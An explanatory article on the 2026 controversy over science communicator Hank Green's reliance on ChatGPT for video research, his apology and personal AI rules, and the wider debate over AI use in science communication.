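# The Hank Green AI controversy and the debate over AI in science communication

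## The two videos and the apology

The Hank Green AI controversy began in the last week of July 2026, when viewers of a YouTube video accused the American science communicator Hank Green of reading a chatbot's words aloud. Green denied this but admitted that he had come to rely heavily on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to research his videos. Within ten days, he had apologised, paused several projects and published rules for his own use of AI. By then the argument had spread from one sentence to the broader question of where AI belongs in explaining science to the public.

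### Hank Green and his audience

Hank Green is a science communicator, someone who explains science to the public, and has done this on YouTube for nearly twenty years. He is also a novelist, comedian and podcaster. He and his brother John Green, who wrote *The Fault in Our Stars*, share the channel Vlogbrothers and founded Complexly, the educational media company that makes SciShow and Crash Course. In an interview with YouTube shortly before the controversy, Hank Green said the company had 88 staff and that its conversion into a non-profit was irreversible.

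Green's audience is very large for educational video. In *‘I’m mortified’*, published in the business magazine Fortune, Rogelberg (2026) counted about 32 million subscribers across his channels and more than 12 million followers on social media. Most of the subscriptions are to Complexly's series. Crash Course has over 17 million subscribers and SciShow almost 8.5 million, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Vlogbrothers has more than 4 million and Green's personal channel, hankschannel, more than 3 million. One person can subscribe to several channels, so the number of individual subscribers is lower than the total. Crash Course videos had drawn 2 billion views by October 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

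The brothers' fans are known as nerdfighters. Green told YouTube that Vlogbrothers tries to build a cohesive community rather than reach the most people. Fans keep an online counter of the days since he last started a new project, which stood at 13 at the time of the interview. The counter is a joke about how often he takes on new projects, and Green later gave overcommitment as a reason for his reliance on AI.

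### What a chatbot does when someone asks it to research a topic

A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. The model generates its reply in small pieces, each a likely continuation of the user's question and the reply so far. It can answer a question about the eyesight of mantis shrimps, for example, from patterns learned in training, without consulting any document. The answer may be right, but it may also contain a false claim or a reference to a nonexistent paper, written just as fluently. People in the field call this failure hallucination.

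Most current chatbots can also search the web. The model turns the question into search queries, a search engine returns pages, and the software adds text from some of them to the prompt. The model then replies based on the expanded prompt, usually with links. If the user objects, the software adds the objection to the prompt and the model writes a revised answer, often beginning with a polite acknowledgement.

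Green had used ChatGPT both to find links to papers, which he then read, and to produce notes that he worked from. When a script is written from a chatbot's notes, the chatbot's selection, emphasis and wording can influence it. Even using a chatbot only to find papers has some influence. A chatbot that finds and summarises material can shape a person's understanding of a subject before they start to explain it, according to Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos*.

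### The star video of 22 July

The first incident concerned a graphic in "You Have Never Seen a Normal Star", a video Green posted to his personal channel on 22 July 2026. Green argued that the stars visible to the naked eye are unusual and give a false idea of the rest. The most common stars, red dwarfs, are too faint to see without a telescope. The graphic showed how much a sphere's volume grows as its radius grows.

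The volume of a sphere is V = (4/3)πr³, where r is the radius. Because the radius is cubed, a sphere twice as wide has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the volume, and one ten times as wide has 1,000 times. A star with a hundred times the Sun's radius could hold a million Suns. Drawings can make this hard to grasp, because a sphere on a screen is a flat disc and a disc of twice the radius has only four times the area, but a good graphic corrects the impression.

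The image in Green's video looked AI-generated and its mathematics was wrong, according to Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy*, which gives a detailed chronology. Green apologised, explained that he had been in a rush and had found the image online, and cut the passage from the video. There is only his word that he found the image rather than generating it, and Plagiarism Today could not establish where it came from. The charge of carelessness holds either way, because anyone who knows the formula can check such an image in a minute.

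### The sentence of 29 July

A week later, on 29 July, Complexly published an episode of "Ask Hank Anything", a series in which Green answers a guest's questions. The guest was the TikTok creator SoupyTime, and the conversation turned to human language. At one point the episode cuts to "future Hank", a label which implies that Green recorded the passage after the conversation. In that passage, he revised his answer to a pointed question. "A better way to say it, and I appreciate the pushback," he began, is that a word is a human invention, and that human inventions come from "bodies and brains working together". Pearl (2026) quotes these remarks in *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use*, a report for the technology site Gizmodo.

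The clip went viral because of the words "I appreciate the pushback". Chatbots often produce this phrase, or something like it, after a user has corrected or challenged them. Many viewers concluded that Green had drafted the passage with a chatbot and had read out its polite reply to an objection as part of the text. This was easier to believe because, as Plagiarism Today pointed out, a Canadian lawmaker had made the same kind of slip only days before. Nobody would notice a host thanking his guest for an objection in a face-to-face exchange, but Green said the phrase in a cutaway, where it seemed to come from nowhere.

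Some viewers noticed that the episode had unusually many on-screen correction cards, each flagging a claim that researchers could not verify, on subjects from cat saliva to mantis shrimp vision. *YouTuber Hank Green Apologises* (Kanchwala, 2026), an article in India's Free Press Journal, describes the cards, but neither Pearl nor Rogelberg mentions them. If the description is accurate, somebody checked the episode before release and told viewers which claims had not been verified, which speaks well of Complexly's fact-checking. It also means that Green made many claims on camera that the checkers could not support. It is unknown whether those claims came from ChatGPT, his memory or the run of the conversation.

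### The X post and the Reddit apology

Green first answered on X, in reply to someone who had asked whether he was reading text from a language model. He said he was not, and that the phrase was an ad-lib meant for SoupyTime. He conceded that the video had an "AI feel" and that he had used ChatGPT "for research on this script", which he had made "under a ton of pressure". *Hank Green's problem is not with AI* (Lindsay, 2026), an essay for the newsletter Embedded, quotes another line of the post: "I was relying too much on generated notes." Green called this a bad habit at a time when he had taken on too much. People reacted badly to the explanation, and he deleted the post.

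He then posted a long comment on Reddit, in the nerdfighters' forum, under a discussion of the X post. The comment was up by 1 August, when Pearl quoted from it. Green wrote that he was "mortified" at having let so many people down and that he had been "relying too heavily on AI as a research aid". He said ChatGPT quickly gave him access to many papers that he had not known existed, but that using it meant he no longer had the freedom to find his own ways into and around a topic. He still maintained that viewers were getting his own takes, based on what he had read, knew and had learned. Those words appear in *If Even Hank Green Uses AI, What Hope Is There* (Donaldson, 2026), a hostile column for the culture site Pajiba that quotes the apology at length.

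Much of the comment was about speed. Green described having a small idea for a video and feeling that he had to get it out fast so he could move on to more important work. He had been moving so quickly, he wrote, that "my own process isn't actually clear to me". In the same passage he told fans that they needed to know his words were his, that he believed this had been true all along, and that he wanted to be able to guarantee it from then on. His admission complicates that defence, because someone who is unsure of his own process can say in good faith that a phrase was his and still be mistaken about where he picked it up.

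In the most quoted lines, Green wrote of the "dopamine" he had been getting from language models and from "doing more and more", and judged it "not healthy for me or good for the world". Dopamine is a brain chemical that people loosely associate with reward. His wife Katherine and his brother John had both told him he was not being healthy. Kanchwala described this as something close to a compulsion, and Donaldson wrote of addiction. Lindsay, who reads the apology as an account of burnout, objected to a headline that said he had confessed to an AI addiction. She is right about the wording, because Green used neither "compulsion" nor "addiction" in the passages Kanchwala and Donaldson quote.

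Green also restated his opinion of AI. He wrote that he was "not a pure AI-hater", but he was deeply disturbed by how companies had trained the models, thought everyone should be alarmed by how fast those companies were trying to consolidate economic power, and worried about the effect on the climate. He expected many readers to disagree with him about whether anyone should use AI at all, and said his audience was more likely to be right than he was. He wrote that he was most scared of "ruining myself for people", although a short time earlier, when talking to YouTube about the freedom to experiment on Vlogbrothers, he had said he did not care if people thought less of the brothers for messing up.

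Green's two statements about his use of AI do not quite match. On Reddit he described using it "to locate papers and other resources", a phrase that Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) also picked out. In an X post he has since deleted, he had mentioned generated notes, which a chatbot writes on a subject and a person then works from. A list of papers leaves all the reading and phrasing to Green, while generated notes give him a chatbot's sentences to read. Neither is the same as an AI-written script, in which a language model has produced some of the wording, and Green has consistently denied using one. But a person working from notes can repeat a phrase without deciding to copy it, and the Reddit statement gives readers less reason to consider that possibility than the X post did.

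### How fans took it

Pearl found many supportive comments on the Reddit thread, along with outright denunciations. One called the affair "disgusting" and predicted that it would set science communication back by years. Most of the negative comments were more ambivalent. One fan argued that, whether or not AI has valid uses, the community the brothers had built over twenty years would never accept it. Another wrote that Green must have forgotten to be awesome, a play on the nerdfighters' motto, "Don't forget to be awesome". These are samples from a forum of committed fans, so they don't show what the 32 million subscribers thought or how many of them noticed.

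Green's earlier comments about AI made the disappointment worse. He had publicly criticized AI-generated video. The Daily Dot's *Pure fad, pure novelty* reports that, after scrolling through clips from Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, he posted a video asking for a single reason why it should exist. Discussing rules for creators in remarks that Digiday published before the controversy, he also said that words written by ChatGPT in a script would be "a failure of the policy". By that standard, the accusation of July 2026 was serious even if the sentence itself was harmless, and viewers who remembered the remark had reason to press him on it.

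Some viewers also began to question SciShow's older work. In 2025 the show had annoyed knitters with a video about knitting, and Green had posted an apology. The Daily Dot reported that some commenters did not accept it as one. Most viewers had blamed the video's problems on human error, but after the "pushback" clip several asked whether AI had written it too. Green said it had not and pointed to Complexly's policy on AI. Plagiarism Today took this as a sign that audiences are less forgiving of mistakes once they suspect AI. Donaldson, who does not follow the brothers, expected people to go back over two years of their videos and wonder whether each small mistake was a hallucination. No published evidence shows that AI wrote the knitting video, but Green had given people a reason to ask, and he could offer only his word and a company policy in response.

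### The pauses and the video of 7 August

In the Reddit comment, Green announced that he would slow down. The reports agree that he was pausing two online puzzle games, SMUSH and 4×3. Rogelberg reported that he also planned to pause videos on hankschannel, while Pearl understood that he would update the channel less often. These were all personal projects, and none of the reported changes affected SciShow or Crash Course. Green said he might make more unscripted videos, speaking straight to camera, while he worked out how to guarantee that his words were his own. According to Kanchwala, he wanted to return to writing like that of a recent meditative video, which he had "felt all the way down".

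On Friday 7 August, Green published a Vlogbrothers video setting out a personal AI policy. It has five rules, including bans on using language models to write, edit or outline his scripts, or as a source. The rules do not forbid using a chatbot to look for papers. Three days later, Plagiarism Today wrote that the video seemed to have brought the controversy to something of an end, and that fans were variously worried, let down, confused and supportive.

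### Conflicting accounts of the line

Journalists continued to give conflicting accounts. On 8 August Scientific American stated that the line "wasn't even the work of a chatbot". It relied on Green's own statement on X, though a picture caption in the same article attributed the claim to him. Two days later Plagiarism Today, whose writer has long been a fan of both brothers, called the matter unclear because Green denies that a chatbot wrote the line and the phrase alone is not enough to prove him wrong. On 27 August an article from UTS said that Green had left AI phrasing in a script and accidentally read it out, and that he had admitted to relying on generative AI for script writing.

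The last of these accounts, the UTS article, is the weakest. It quotes nothing from Green to support either claim, and in every quotation in the other reports he admits using AI for research but denies using it for writing. It also misspells the name of his company, Complexly, as "Complexity". The author, who studies the ethics of YouTubers, argues that creators such as Green adopt standards that no regulator requires, and he didn't need to establish what happened to make that argument. Still, a reader who first learned of the story there would think Green had admitted to writing with AI, which he denies.

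Accounts also differ on whether Green had a script. Cobb (2026), in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning*, an article for the entertainment site TheWrap, wrote that Green denied reading from a script, and placed the episode in August. But Green's X post referred to "this script", and Axios reported only that he said the phrase was an unscripted ad-lib. Most likely, Green prepared a script with ChatGPT's help and, by his account, added the four words while speaking.

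Green certainly spoke the sentence, and nobody disputes that he used ChatGPT in preparing the episode. His admissions about notes and haste are credible because they harmed him. He is the only witness for his claims that he improvised the phrase, that he meant it for SoupyTime and that no language model has written any of his scripts. The accounts in Scientific American, Plagiarism Today and the UTS article cite no draft of the script, ChatGPT conversation or unedited footage, any of which might settle the matter. SoupyTime could at least say whether there had been an objection.

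How often Green worked from chatbot-generated notes is just as uncertain. In the passages that reporters quoted, he did not say when he began using them or which videos he had made that way. This matters more for judging his work as a whole than the origin of four words, because a chatbot's errors or omissions could have entered a script even if he wrote all of it himself.

Lindsay quotes the journalist Alex Shultz, who thought it would be bad if Green's denial about the line was a lie and probably worse if it was true, because that would mean Green had started to talk like a chatbot.

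The argument continued after the news about Green had died down. In an early column, *Creators and Platforms Are Grappling With AI Usage in Real Time*, Cobb (2026) treated the affair as a sign that audiences were losing patience with AI. By 25 August, she was reporting that creators and the brands that work with them were reconsidering their own use of it. Adam Ragusea, a YouTuber with more than 2.5 million subscribers, asked in a video what professional standards should apply to people who do the kind of work he and Green do. The August coverage came too early to show how long Green's pauses would last or whether he would keep to his rules.

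## The case for keeping AI out of science communication

The strictest answer to Ragusea's question about professional standards is that science communicators should not use generative AI at any stage of their work. The nerdfighter in Pearl's report who said the community would never accept AI was in effect asking for this. Donaldson comes close to it in her Pajiba column, where she mocks even people who organise their schedules with AI. The fullest statement of this position by someone in Green's line of work is aeta's blog post *Hank Green, Science, History, and Misinformation*. The blogger, who covers newly published research for an organisation, never uses language models and thinks other science communicators shouldn't either.

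Probably only a minority of science communicators refuse to use AI at all. The few communicators Scientific American interviewed were much warier of using AI in what they publish than behind the scenes. One of them, the molecular biologist Raven Baxter, uses it for coding and for learning what interests her audience, but prefers to ask other scientists about subjects outside her expertise.

### The audience came for a person

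The argument is that viewers can look up facts about red dwarfs, but they watch Green expecting to also learn what a particular curious person noticed and made of those facts. Donaldson writes that Green's work and fortune are built on his words. Plagiarism Today explains the anger similarly, saying that the brothers present everything they make as an expression of who they are, and that fans feared the connection they felt was not real.

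If research is part of the thinking, this becomes an argument against using AI at every stage. People researching a subject decide which papers to open, which to abandon and what is surprising enough to pursue. If they start from a chatbot's list of papers and summary, they make fewer of these decisions themselves. Axios complained of a climate in which people see no difference between using a chatbot to guide their thoughts and using it to generate a whole work. People who abstain from AI would reply that the two differ only in degree.

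Green had already made part of the critics' case himself. In *Hank Green*, an episode of the podcast Signed apparently recorded earlier in 2026, he told its host, the lawyer Anita Sharma, that he disliked having AI produce first drafts because his ideas come to him while he is drafting. He said of a script that starts from a chatbot's draft, "it's not your writing at that point". If drafting produces ideas, searching and reading presumably do too, and Green conceded this in his apology when he regretted no longer finding his own ways into a topic.

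The best reply is that other people have always chosen much of what a communicator reads. Search engines rank pages by formulas that their users never see. Green told Sharma that before chatbots he found papers by following citations, which was slow and hit-and-miss. Other researchers had chosen those citations. Presenters also rely on human researchers. In The Verge's *Hank Green will gladly take billionaire money for education videos* (2026), an interview about Complexly, Green said that the company makes popular shows in which neither brother is involved. Viewers accept this, so help with selecting material can't by itself break the bargain.

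aeta is unimpressed by the comparison with human help. Busy people have always leaned on underlings and then blamed them for mistakes, the blogger writes, and ChatGPT is the culmination of the idea that a person deserves underlings who obey at once. There is a real difference here, since a presenter can credit a human researcher, ask how she knows something and hear her object. A chatbot also does more than a search engine when it explains, in finished sentences, what the papers amount to.

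This argument is strong against AI-generated notes but fairly weak against using a chatbot to find papers that the communicator then reads. Its strength also depends on the kind of video. A Vlogbrothers monologue is worth little if the thoughts in it are not Green's, whereas a student watching a Crash Course lesson mainly needs it to be accurate and clear.

### Nobody can inspect the process

Viewers see only the finished video, not the searches, notes and drafts behind it, so Donaldson thinks a creator who admits to using AI will find it almost impossible to regain trust. Green says he used it only for notes and research, but he also says his wife and brother thought his use was unhealthy, and Donaldson asks whether anyone can believe his claim that it was so limited. She also wonders how bad things got in the work where nobody noticed. aeta goes further and suspects that creators who confess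 to one very specific use are lying and probably do something more controversial too.

The worry is reasonable because science communication depends on trust. Joe Hanson, who hosts the PBS series Be Smart and has used AI himself to get through complex topics, told Scientific American that trust is "our currency", because people come to science communicators for reliable explanations of things they find hard to understand. Viewers who could easily check the physics would have less need for the video. Green's remark that his own process wasn't clear to him adds to the worry.

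Still, doubt about a video is not evidence that it contains an error. In SciShow's 2025 knitting episode, according to The Daily Dot, Green described stitches as "knots" that relax into low-energy states, and suggested that knitting had developed largely through intuition and trial and error. Knitters strongly disputed that and said the episode ignored how much mathematics their craft involves. aeta finds in it every way that relying on a language model can go wrong. But a hurried human writer who doesn't knit could make the same mistakes. aeta's own years in non-fiction publishing, among reference books full of copied errors, show how easily people do. Knitters could tell that the episode was wrong without knowing how it was written, and its errors don't show whether a chatbot was involved.

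How far an admission of chatbot use should lower a viewer's confidence in old videos depends on how many of them she thinks relied on a chatbot and how much that raises the error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that she expects 2 claims in 100 to be wrong when a person does all the research and 4 in 100 when that person works from a chatbot's notes. If she now thinks half the old videos came from such notes, she should expect 3 wrong claims in 100, up from 2. That is a reason to check a claim before relying on it, but hardly a reason to discard twenty years of work, much of it older than ChatGPT. If the two error rates are the same, the admission gives her no reason to change her estimate of the videos' accuracy.

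aeta's suspicion of people who confess has a further defect. If every limited admission is a sign of something worse, no creator can ever give evidence in his own favour, and the ones who keep quiet come out ahead. The argument works better as advice about the future. A communicator who has never used AI can make a simple promise, while one who uses it a little must ask the audience to trust his account of how much. The simple promise is no easier to verify, though, and viewers would be taking his word for it in either case.

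### What the tools cost other people

Many abstainers would object to ChatGPT even if Green had disclosed using it from the start. They complain that AI companies built their models from the work of writers and artists who never agreed to it, that data centres use a great deal of energy while the climate warms, and that the industry is concentrating economic power in very few hands. Donaldson calls the technology a "plagiarism machine" and accuses chief executives of forcing it on people who are then expected to accept mediocre work. In their view, anyone who uses a chatbot supports all of this, however carefully they check its answers.

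These objections apply to every use of AI. If using a model is wrong because it was trained on people's work without their consent, it is just as wrong for a programmer or an oncologist as for a YouTuber. That doesn't refute the objection, but it means the objection can't justify a rule specifically for science communicators. Anyone who welcomes language models in medical research also already accepts that using them isn't always wrong.

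Abstainers divide over whether scientists should use AI. Those who regard the models as stolen goods could hardly make an exception for scientists, but the blogger aeta thinks working scientists may have good reasons to use language models, and trusts credible scientists who say this helps them. A scientist might, for instance, search hundreds of papers for an effect that nobody set out to study, such as whether cancer patients who happened to be taking statins had smaller tumours. The refusal is therefore about Green's job, because he summarises and entertains, and lacks a specialist's ability to vet the results.

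The moral objections relate to people like Green in two ways. Companies have trained AI on educational videos, among other material, so science communicators are being asked to adopt tools built partly from their colleagues' work. Many of Green's fans also hold these objections and believed he shared them.

### Whether Green contradicted himself

The Daily Dot reported that Green, in his video about Sora 2, said OpenAI had "launched a lawsuit magnet into the world" by letting people make fake footage of celebrities and historical figures. He argued that such fakes should be harder to make, and that anyone willing to create a feed of them should not be running OpenAI. Viewers were grateful. One felt vindicated, and another wrote that nobody else in their life was reacting adequately to AI. Less than a year later, viewers learned that Green had been relying on OpenAI's chatbot.

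Green had also criticised how companies get their training data. He told The Verge in February 2026 that YouTube was training AI on creators' videos under a licence that people accepted "because they had no choice", and that other companies had used "non-consensual data". He said he had made a video about it and that YouTube had barely responded.

Some critics of AI distrusted Green as a fellow critic well before July 2026, for a quite different reason. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), a post on the blog fromjason.xyz, attacked his admiring interview with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It also attacked "We've Lost Control of AI", a SciShow video paid for by the campaign group Control AI. The post argues that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from present harms and helps large companies, which would benefit if new rules shut out open-source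 rivals. The warnings could still be true even if companies might gain from them, and the blogger could not say whether Green saw the matter this way.

Green's contempt was for writing with AI, and he had not told people to avoid chatbots for research. In the interview with Sharma, he called AI "a useful first step in research" and said it was best on subjects he knew little about, because it led him to papers he could then read. He warned that users can't tell what it has missed, and said creators had managed perfectly well without AI and should feel free to continue without it. But he said people who post text that sounds like Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, ought to be embarrassed. Viewers would soon accuse him of sounding like ChatGPT. His comment about a failure of policy, in Digiday's *Why YouTube and TikTok creators aren’t going all-in on AI-generated videos*, also concerned words in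 a script.

The charge of inconsistency is therefore weak on finding papers, which he had discussed openly, at least on a podcast. It is stronger on generated notes, which go well beyond a first step, and strongest on training data, because he relied on ChatGPT while objecting to how companies had trained such models. That was awkward even for someone "not a pure AI-hater". On climate, he distinguished in his apology between wanting the technology never to exist and asking companies not to make "our biggest problem worse". Donaldson reports that many fans saw Green's position on AI and data centres as fence-sitting. The position is coherent, much like that of a driver who campaigns against oil companies, but someone who knew him mainly from the Sora video would not have guessed it. Whether he was consistent does not affect whether his criticisms of AI were correct.

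### The example he set

Donaldson put the last argument into her headline, *If Even Hank Green Uses AI, What Hope Is There For the Rest of Us?* She expected AI to appeal to "smarmy tech bros" and clickbait merchants. She fears that because a generation associates Green with honest curiosity, his dependence on AI will make it harder for people to refuse it at work or at school, and lead them to expect less of what they watch.

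Baxter told Scientific American she hopes communicators can "rebel against it" and go back to relying on one another, which suggests a more practical version of the argument. Calling a scientist gets a communicator an answer and also maintains a relationship that may help the next person who calls, which asking a chatbot doesn't do. The loss from a single question is tiny, but if everybody switches, communicators may lose the habit of asking people, even though nobody decided to end it.

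However, private use sets no example until somebody finds out, and the public then saw a well-loved man apologise and put projects on hold. Another creator could easily take that as a warning. aeta is glad to be able to point to someone whose livelihood was at risk because he used language models, and who listened to the people close to him. Donaldson herself calls Green's retreat from AI a drop in the ocean. If she is right, his use of it can't have had much effect either. His casual recommendation on Sharma's podcast is better evidence of normalising AI than his private use, but even there he encouraged people who wanted nothing to do with it.

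### If the chatbot's answers were accurate

aeta's main reason for refusing is that the answers are not reliable enough. The blogger once worked for a publisher with databases and shelves of old trivia books, and saw many false facts get past dozens of clever colleagues who weren't especially busy, because each assumed that an earlier book had been checked. AI companies then trained models on text of this kind, together with web pages that people had written to rank well on Google. A popular misconception can appear in such material far more often than its correction. A generalist like Green is badly placed to notice when a model repeats one, since the people who would spot it are the knitters or the doctors.

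aeta also holds that language models can't interpret brand-new research, because no consensus about it has formed. That is too sweeping for a chatbot with web search, which can draw on the new paper itself. How often the resulting summary is faithful is a question of measurement, and the answer changes as the models do.

If chatbot answers became as accurate as careful human research, aeta's objection would no longer apply, and most of the suspicion about factual errors in past videos would go away. The claim that viewers came for Green's own thinking would stand, because even a correct AI summary wouldn't be his. The complaints about training data, energy and economic power would also remain, because they don't depend on accuracy. The worry about setting an example would be only as strong as these remaining objections, except for Baxter's concern about community. That concern would become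 more pressing, because communicators who could rely on a chatbot to be right would have less reason to call a scientist.

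## The case for researching with AI but writing without it

Most of the communicators whom Scientific American interviewed accept that a chatbot may help behind the scenes, but they want a person to choose the words that reach the public. On this view, Green's mistake in July was relying on AI too heavily. Searching for papers with ChatGPT is acceptable, but reading its sentences aloud would not be.

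Kanta Dihal, an associate professor of science communication at Imperial College London, gave the magazine the main argument for using AI in research. Scientists publish so much, and communicators are under such pressure to produce quickly, that keeping up at a human pace is almost impossible. She would welcome a system that does "the filtering and the data trawling".

Her argument fits some jobs better than others. The writers of a weekly science news show have to follow dozens of fields and need a filter. Someone making a single video about red dwarfs needs perhaps ten good papers on the subject and can ignore nearly everything else published that year. Green usually made single-topic videos like this on his personal channel.

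Joe Hanson of Be Smart has used AI much as Green did, to "wade through the complexity" of his topics. But he thinks no gain in efficiency is worth damaging the relationship with an audience, and that each communicator's choice about AI should depend on how their audience reacts. Raven Baxter uses AI more narrowly, only for coding and audience research, and asks other scientists about unfamiliar subjects.

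A newcomer to a subject gains the most from a quick AI overview, because she doesn't yet know which words to search for, but she is also the least likely to notice when the overview is lopsided. A scientist can supply the search terms and correct the balance over the phone, but may take days to call back, which matters to someone with a video deadline.

### How many communicators use AI

A handful of interviews can't show how common this position is. The best figures on science communicators come from a 2025 survey of members of the Science Writers and Communicators of Canada, reported in *SWCC Approves Generative AI Ethical Guidelines*. Of the respondents, 16% used generative AI frequently and 36% occasionally, while a large minority, 38%, did not use it and did not plan to.

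*Navigating Generative AI*, Lavender's (2026) talk on the results, describes an online survey with a non-random sample. The survey was also small, as the association represents only a little over 200 people. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more eager to reply, and the comments Lavender quotes are strong. One member feared losing a "competitive edge" without AI. Another called AI's existence offensive and said that it "demeans the craft I have honed".

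Members who used AI used it to summarise complex topics, brainstorm, translate, and write and edit. The writing and editing suggests that some Canadian communicators were already using AI for more than research, although the association's announcement doesn't give the proportion.

Many climate communicators seem to use AI without being ready to recommend it. *2025-2026 Temperature Check* (2026) is a survey in which more than a quarter of respondents were primarily journalists. Fewer than 25% of respondents said they never used AI for climate communication, but only a little over 30% thought it could play a positive role there.

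Science journalists appear to be cautious for a different reason. *Role and perceptions of AI in science journalists' work* (Weitkamp, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) surveyed journalists in Brazil, India and the UK and found that many used AI for simple tasks such as transcription and writing support. They were interested in using it for harder tasks such as data analysis, but fears about accuracy seemed to hold them back. British journalists were the most reluctant. This doesn't fit the division between research and writing very well, because the journalists considered help with writing a simple task.

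Journalists in general appear closer to the compromise. Reynolds (2026), writing for the public relations company Cision about its annual survey, reports that 43% of respondents used generative AI for research and 27% used it to create content. The share who didn't use it at all fell from 33% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. The respondents cover every subject, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how science communicators use AI.

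### Green's five rules

Green's policy of 7 August 2026 turns the compromise into five promises. UTS printed them all in the same article that wrongly reported that he had admitted to writing scripts with AI. There is less reason to doubt its list of promises, since a shorter summary in Plagiarism Today agrees with it on scripts, theses and sources.

The first rule bars a language model from writing, editing or outlining any portion of a script, so Green can't ask ChatGPT to put his points in order or tighten a paragraph he has written. He can still ask it for background or for objections to an idea. The word "outlined" is hard to apply because chatbots often return notes under headings, with the main point first, and a person who writes from such notes section by section is following an outline, even if he doesn't call it one. The rule also applies only to scripts. Green had said he might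 make more unscripted videos, and he could speak from a chatbot's notes in those without breaking the rule.

Under the second rule, the thesis of a video must come from a human, such as Green or a colleague. Green can't ask a chatbot what to argue, but he may ask it to criticize an argument he already has. But people are poor at tracing where their ideas began. If ChatGPT puts a surprising finding at the top of a summary and Green builds a video around it, he may sincerely remember the idea as his own.

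The third rule excludes AI-generated images and music and commits Green to doing his best to remove any that get in by accident. It doesn't mention synthetic voices or video clips, though a clip is presumably a series of images.

The fourth rule is that Green will never trust a language model's output as a source. He may read what a chatbot tells him, but he must find support for it elsewhere before repeating it. This protects against invented facts and nonexistent papers if he looks each one up. It helps much less with omissions, because he has nothing to look up when the chatbot leaves out a study.

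The fifth rule requires the description of every informational or educational video to link to primary sources, meaning the studies or datasets in which findings first appeared. Viewers can check whether Green keeps this promise, which they can't easily do with the other four. But it is unclear whether every claim needs a link, whether Green must have read the whole of a paper before linking to it, and whether a Vlogbrothers monologue that mentions a study in passing counts as informational.

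None of the rules requires Green to tell viewers that he researched a video with AI. He could find papers with ChatGPT, link to them and keep all five promises without ever mentioning the chatbot.

### What the rules would have changed in July

If AI made the star graphic, the third rule would have required Green to remove it, whether he generated it or found it online. He had already cut the passage in July, before the rule existed. The rule might not have kept the graphic out of the video in the first place, because it doesn't require him to check where an image came from before he uses it.

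The wrong volumes are a separate problem. A human illustrator's graphic with the same bad arithmetic would have passed the third and fourth rules, and a link to a study of red dwarfs wouldn't have corrected it. Someone had to calculate the volumes from the radius to find the error, and none of the five rules calls for that check.

AI-generated notes are harder to judge. Green would break the first rule if he copied a sentence from them into a script or used them as an outline, and he would also have to confirm their claims elsewhere. But he could ask for notes, read them for an overview, put them away and write the script himself. The rules therefore allow a milder form of the reliance on AI that he apologised for. If he improvised "I appreciate the pushback", as he maintains, the rules don't apply to that phrase.

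### The company policy he already had

Complexly has had an AI policy since 2023, and Green linked to it after the accusations, according to *Creator’s AI controversy is a reminder to talk openly* by Trusting News, which trains journalists to earn public trust.

Green was presumably talking about this policy when he told Digiday that it would have failed if a script contained ChatGPT's words. The Digiday article is undated, but it appeared on the site beside coverage of third-quarter results for 2025 and a subscription offer that ended on 12 December, so he must have made the remark at least seven months before the controversy.

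Green's remark to Digiday and his first rule of 2026 both exclude AI wording. The new rules add promises about outlines, theses, images and links, and they are his own, whereas the older policy is the company's. He says that no chatbot wrote any of his scripts. If that is true, he kept to the standard he had described to Digiday and still came to depend on AI-generated notes. Of the new promises, only those about outlines and theses might prevent that dependence, and they are also the hardest for him to be sure he has kept.

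### One video from question to fact-check

Suppose a communicator wants to make a video about mantis shrimps. They have a reputation for extraordinary colour vision because their eyes have about a dozen kinds of colour receptor, while human eyes have three. She wonders whether the shrimps see colours that people can't, and she decides to follow Green's rules.

| Step | What she does | What the rules allow |
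|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks what a dozen kinds of receptor let the animal see | She may ask a chatbot for background |
| Search | Looks for studies of mantis shrimp vision | A chatbot may do the searching |
| Shortlist | Picks six papers out of forty | A chatbot may pick them, since no rule covers selection |
| Reading | Reads the six papers | A chatbot may explain a passage, but she can't rely on its explanation as a source |
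| Notes | Writes down findings and doubts | A chatbot may write notes if they don't serve as an outline and she confirms their claims |
| Thesis | Decides what the video will argue | The idea must come from a person, though a chatbot may criticise it |
| Script | Orders the points and writes the words | A chatbot may not write, edit or outline any of it |
| Fact-check | Compares each claim with the papers and adds links | A chatbot may point out possible errors, but it can't settle them or rewrite the lines |

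She has a lot of freedom until she reaches the thesis and almost none when she writes the script. Two people could follow the table faithfully and make quite different videos.

Imagine that one of the forty papers reports an experiment in which trained mantis shrimps confused colours that people easily tell apart. A communicator who reads it will probably argue that having more receptors doesn't guarantee finer colour vision. Another communicator works from a chatbot's notes, which describe the receptors accurately but leave out the experiment. She finds each statement in a paper and links to it. She writes the script herself and gets every fact right, but her viewers come away believing that mantis shrimps see more colours than people do.

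### Where research turns into writing

The second video shows the problem with keeping AI out of the script but not the research. Choosing six papers out of forty and summarizing them is much of the work of forming a thesis. If a chatbot does both, the communicator may write every word and still be explaining the chatbot's view of the subject.

A shortlist can easily mislead. Suppose ten of the forty papers challenge the popular account of mantis shrimp vision. Even if a chatbot picked six papers at random, it would have about a 15% chance of missing all ten, and a higher chance if its search favoured papers that repeat the popular account. The communicator can't tell from the six titles what is missing, though a person following citations by hand could miss the same ten papers.

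Defenders of researching with AI reply that reading the primary sources restores the communicator's judgement. A full paper gives the methods, the number of animals and the authors' doubts, any of which a summary may omit. It also cites other work, including some that its authors dispute. If just one of the six papers mentions a challenger, she can follow the reference to work that the chatbot didn't list. She may finish with a thesis that contradicts the summary she started from, and nobody could then reasonably claim that the chatbot chose it for her.

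This reply is persuasive when the communicator does the reading. But Dihal's argument was that people can't keep up at a human pace, and a chatbot that finds forty papers in a minute doesn't shorten the time a person needs to read one properly. A communicator who turned to AI because she was short of time is also more likely to stop at the summary. Green's experience counts against the defenders too. He says he read the papers ChatGPT found, yet he told fans that using it this way had harmed his work. That is only one man's impression, but he had an incentive to say that the reading had been enough.

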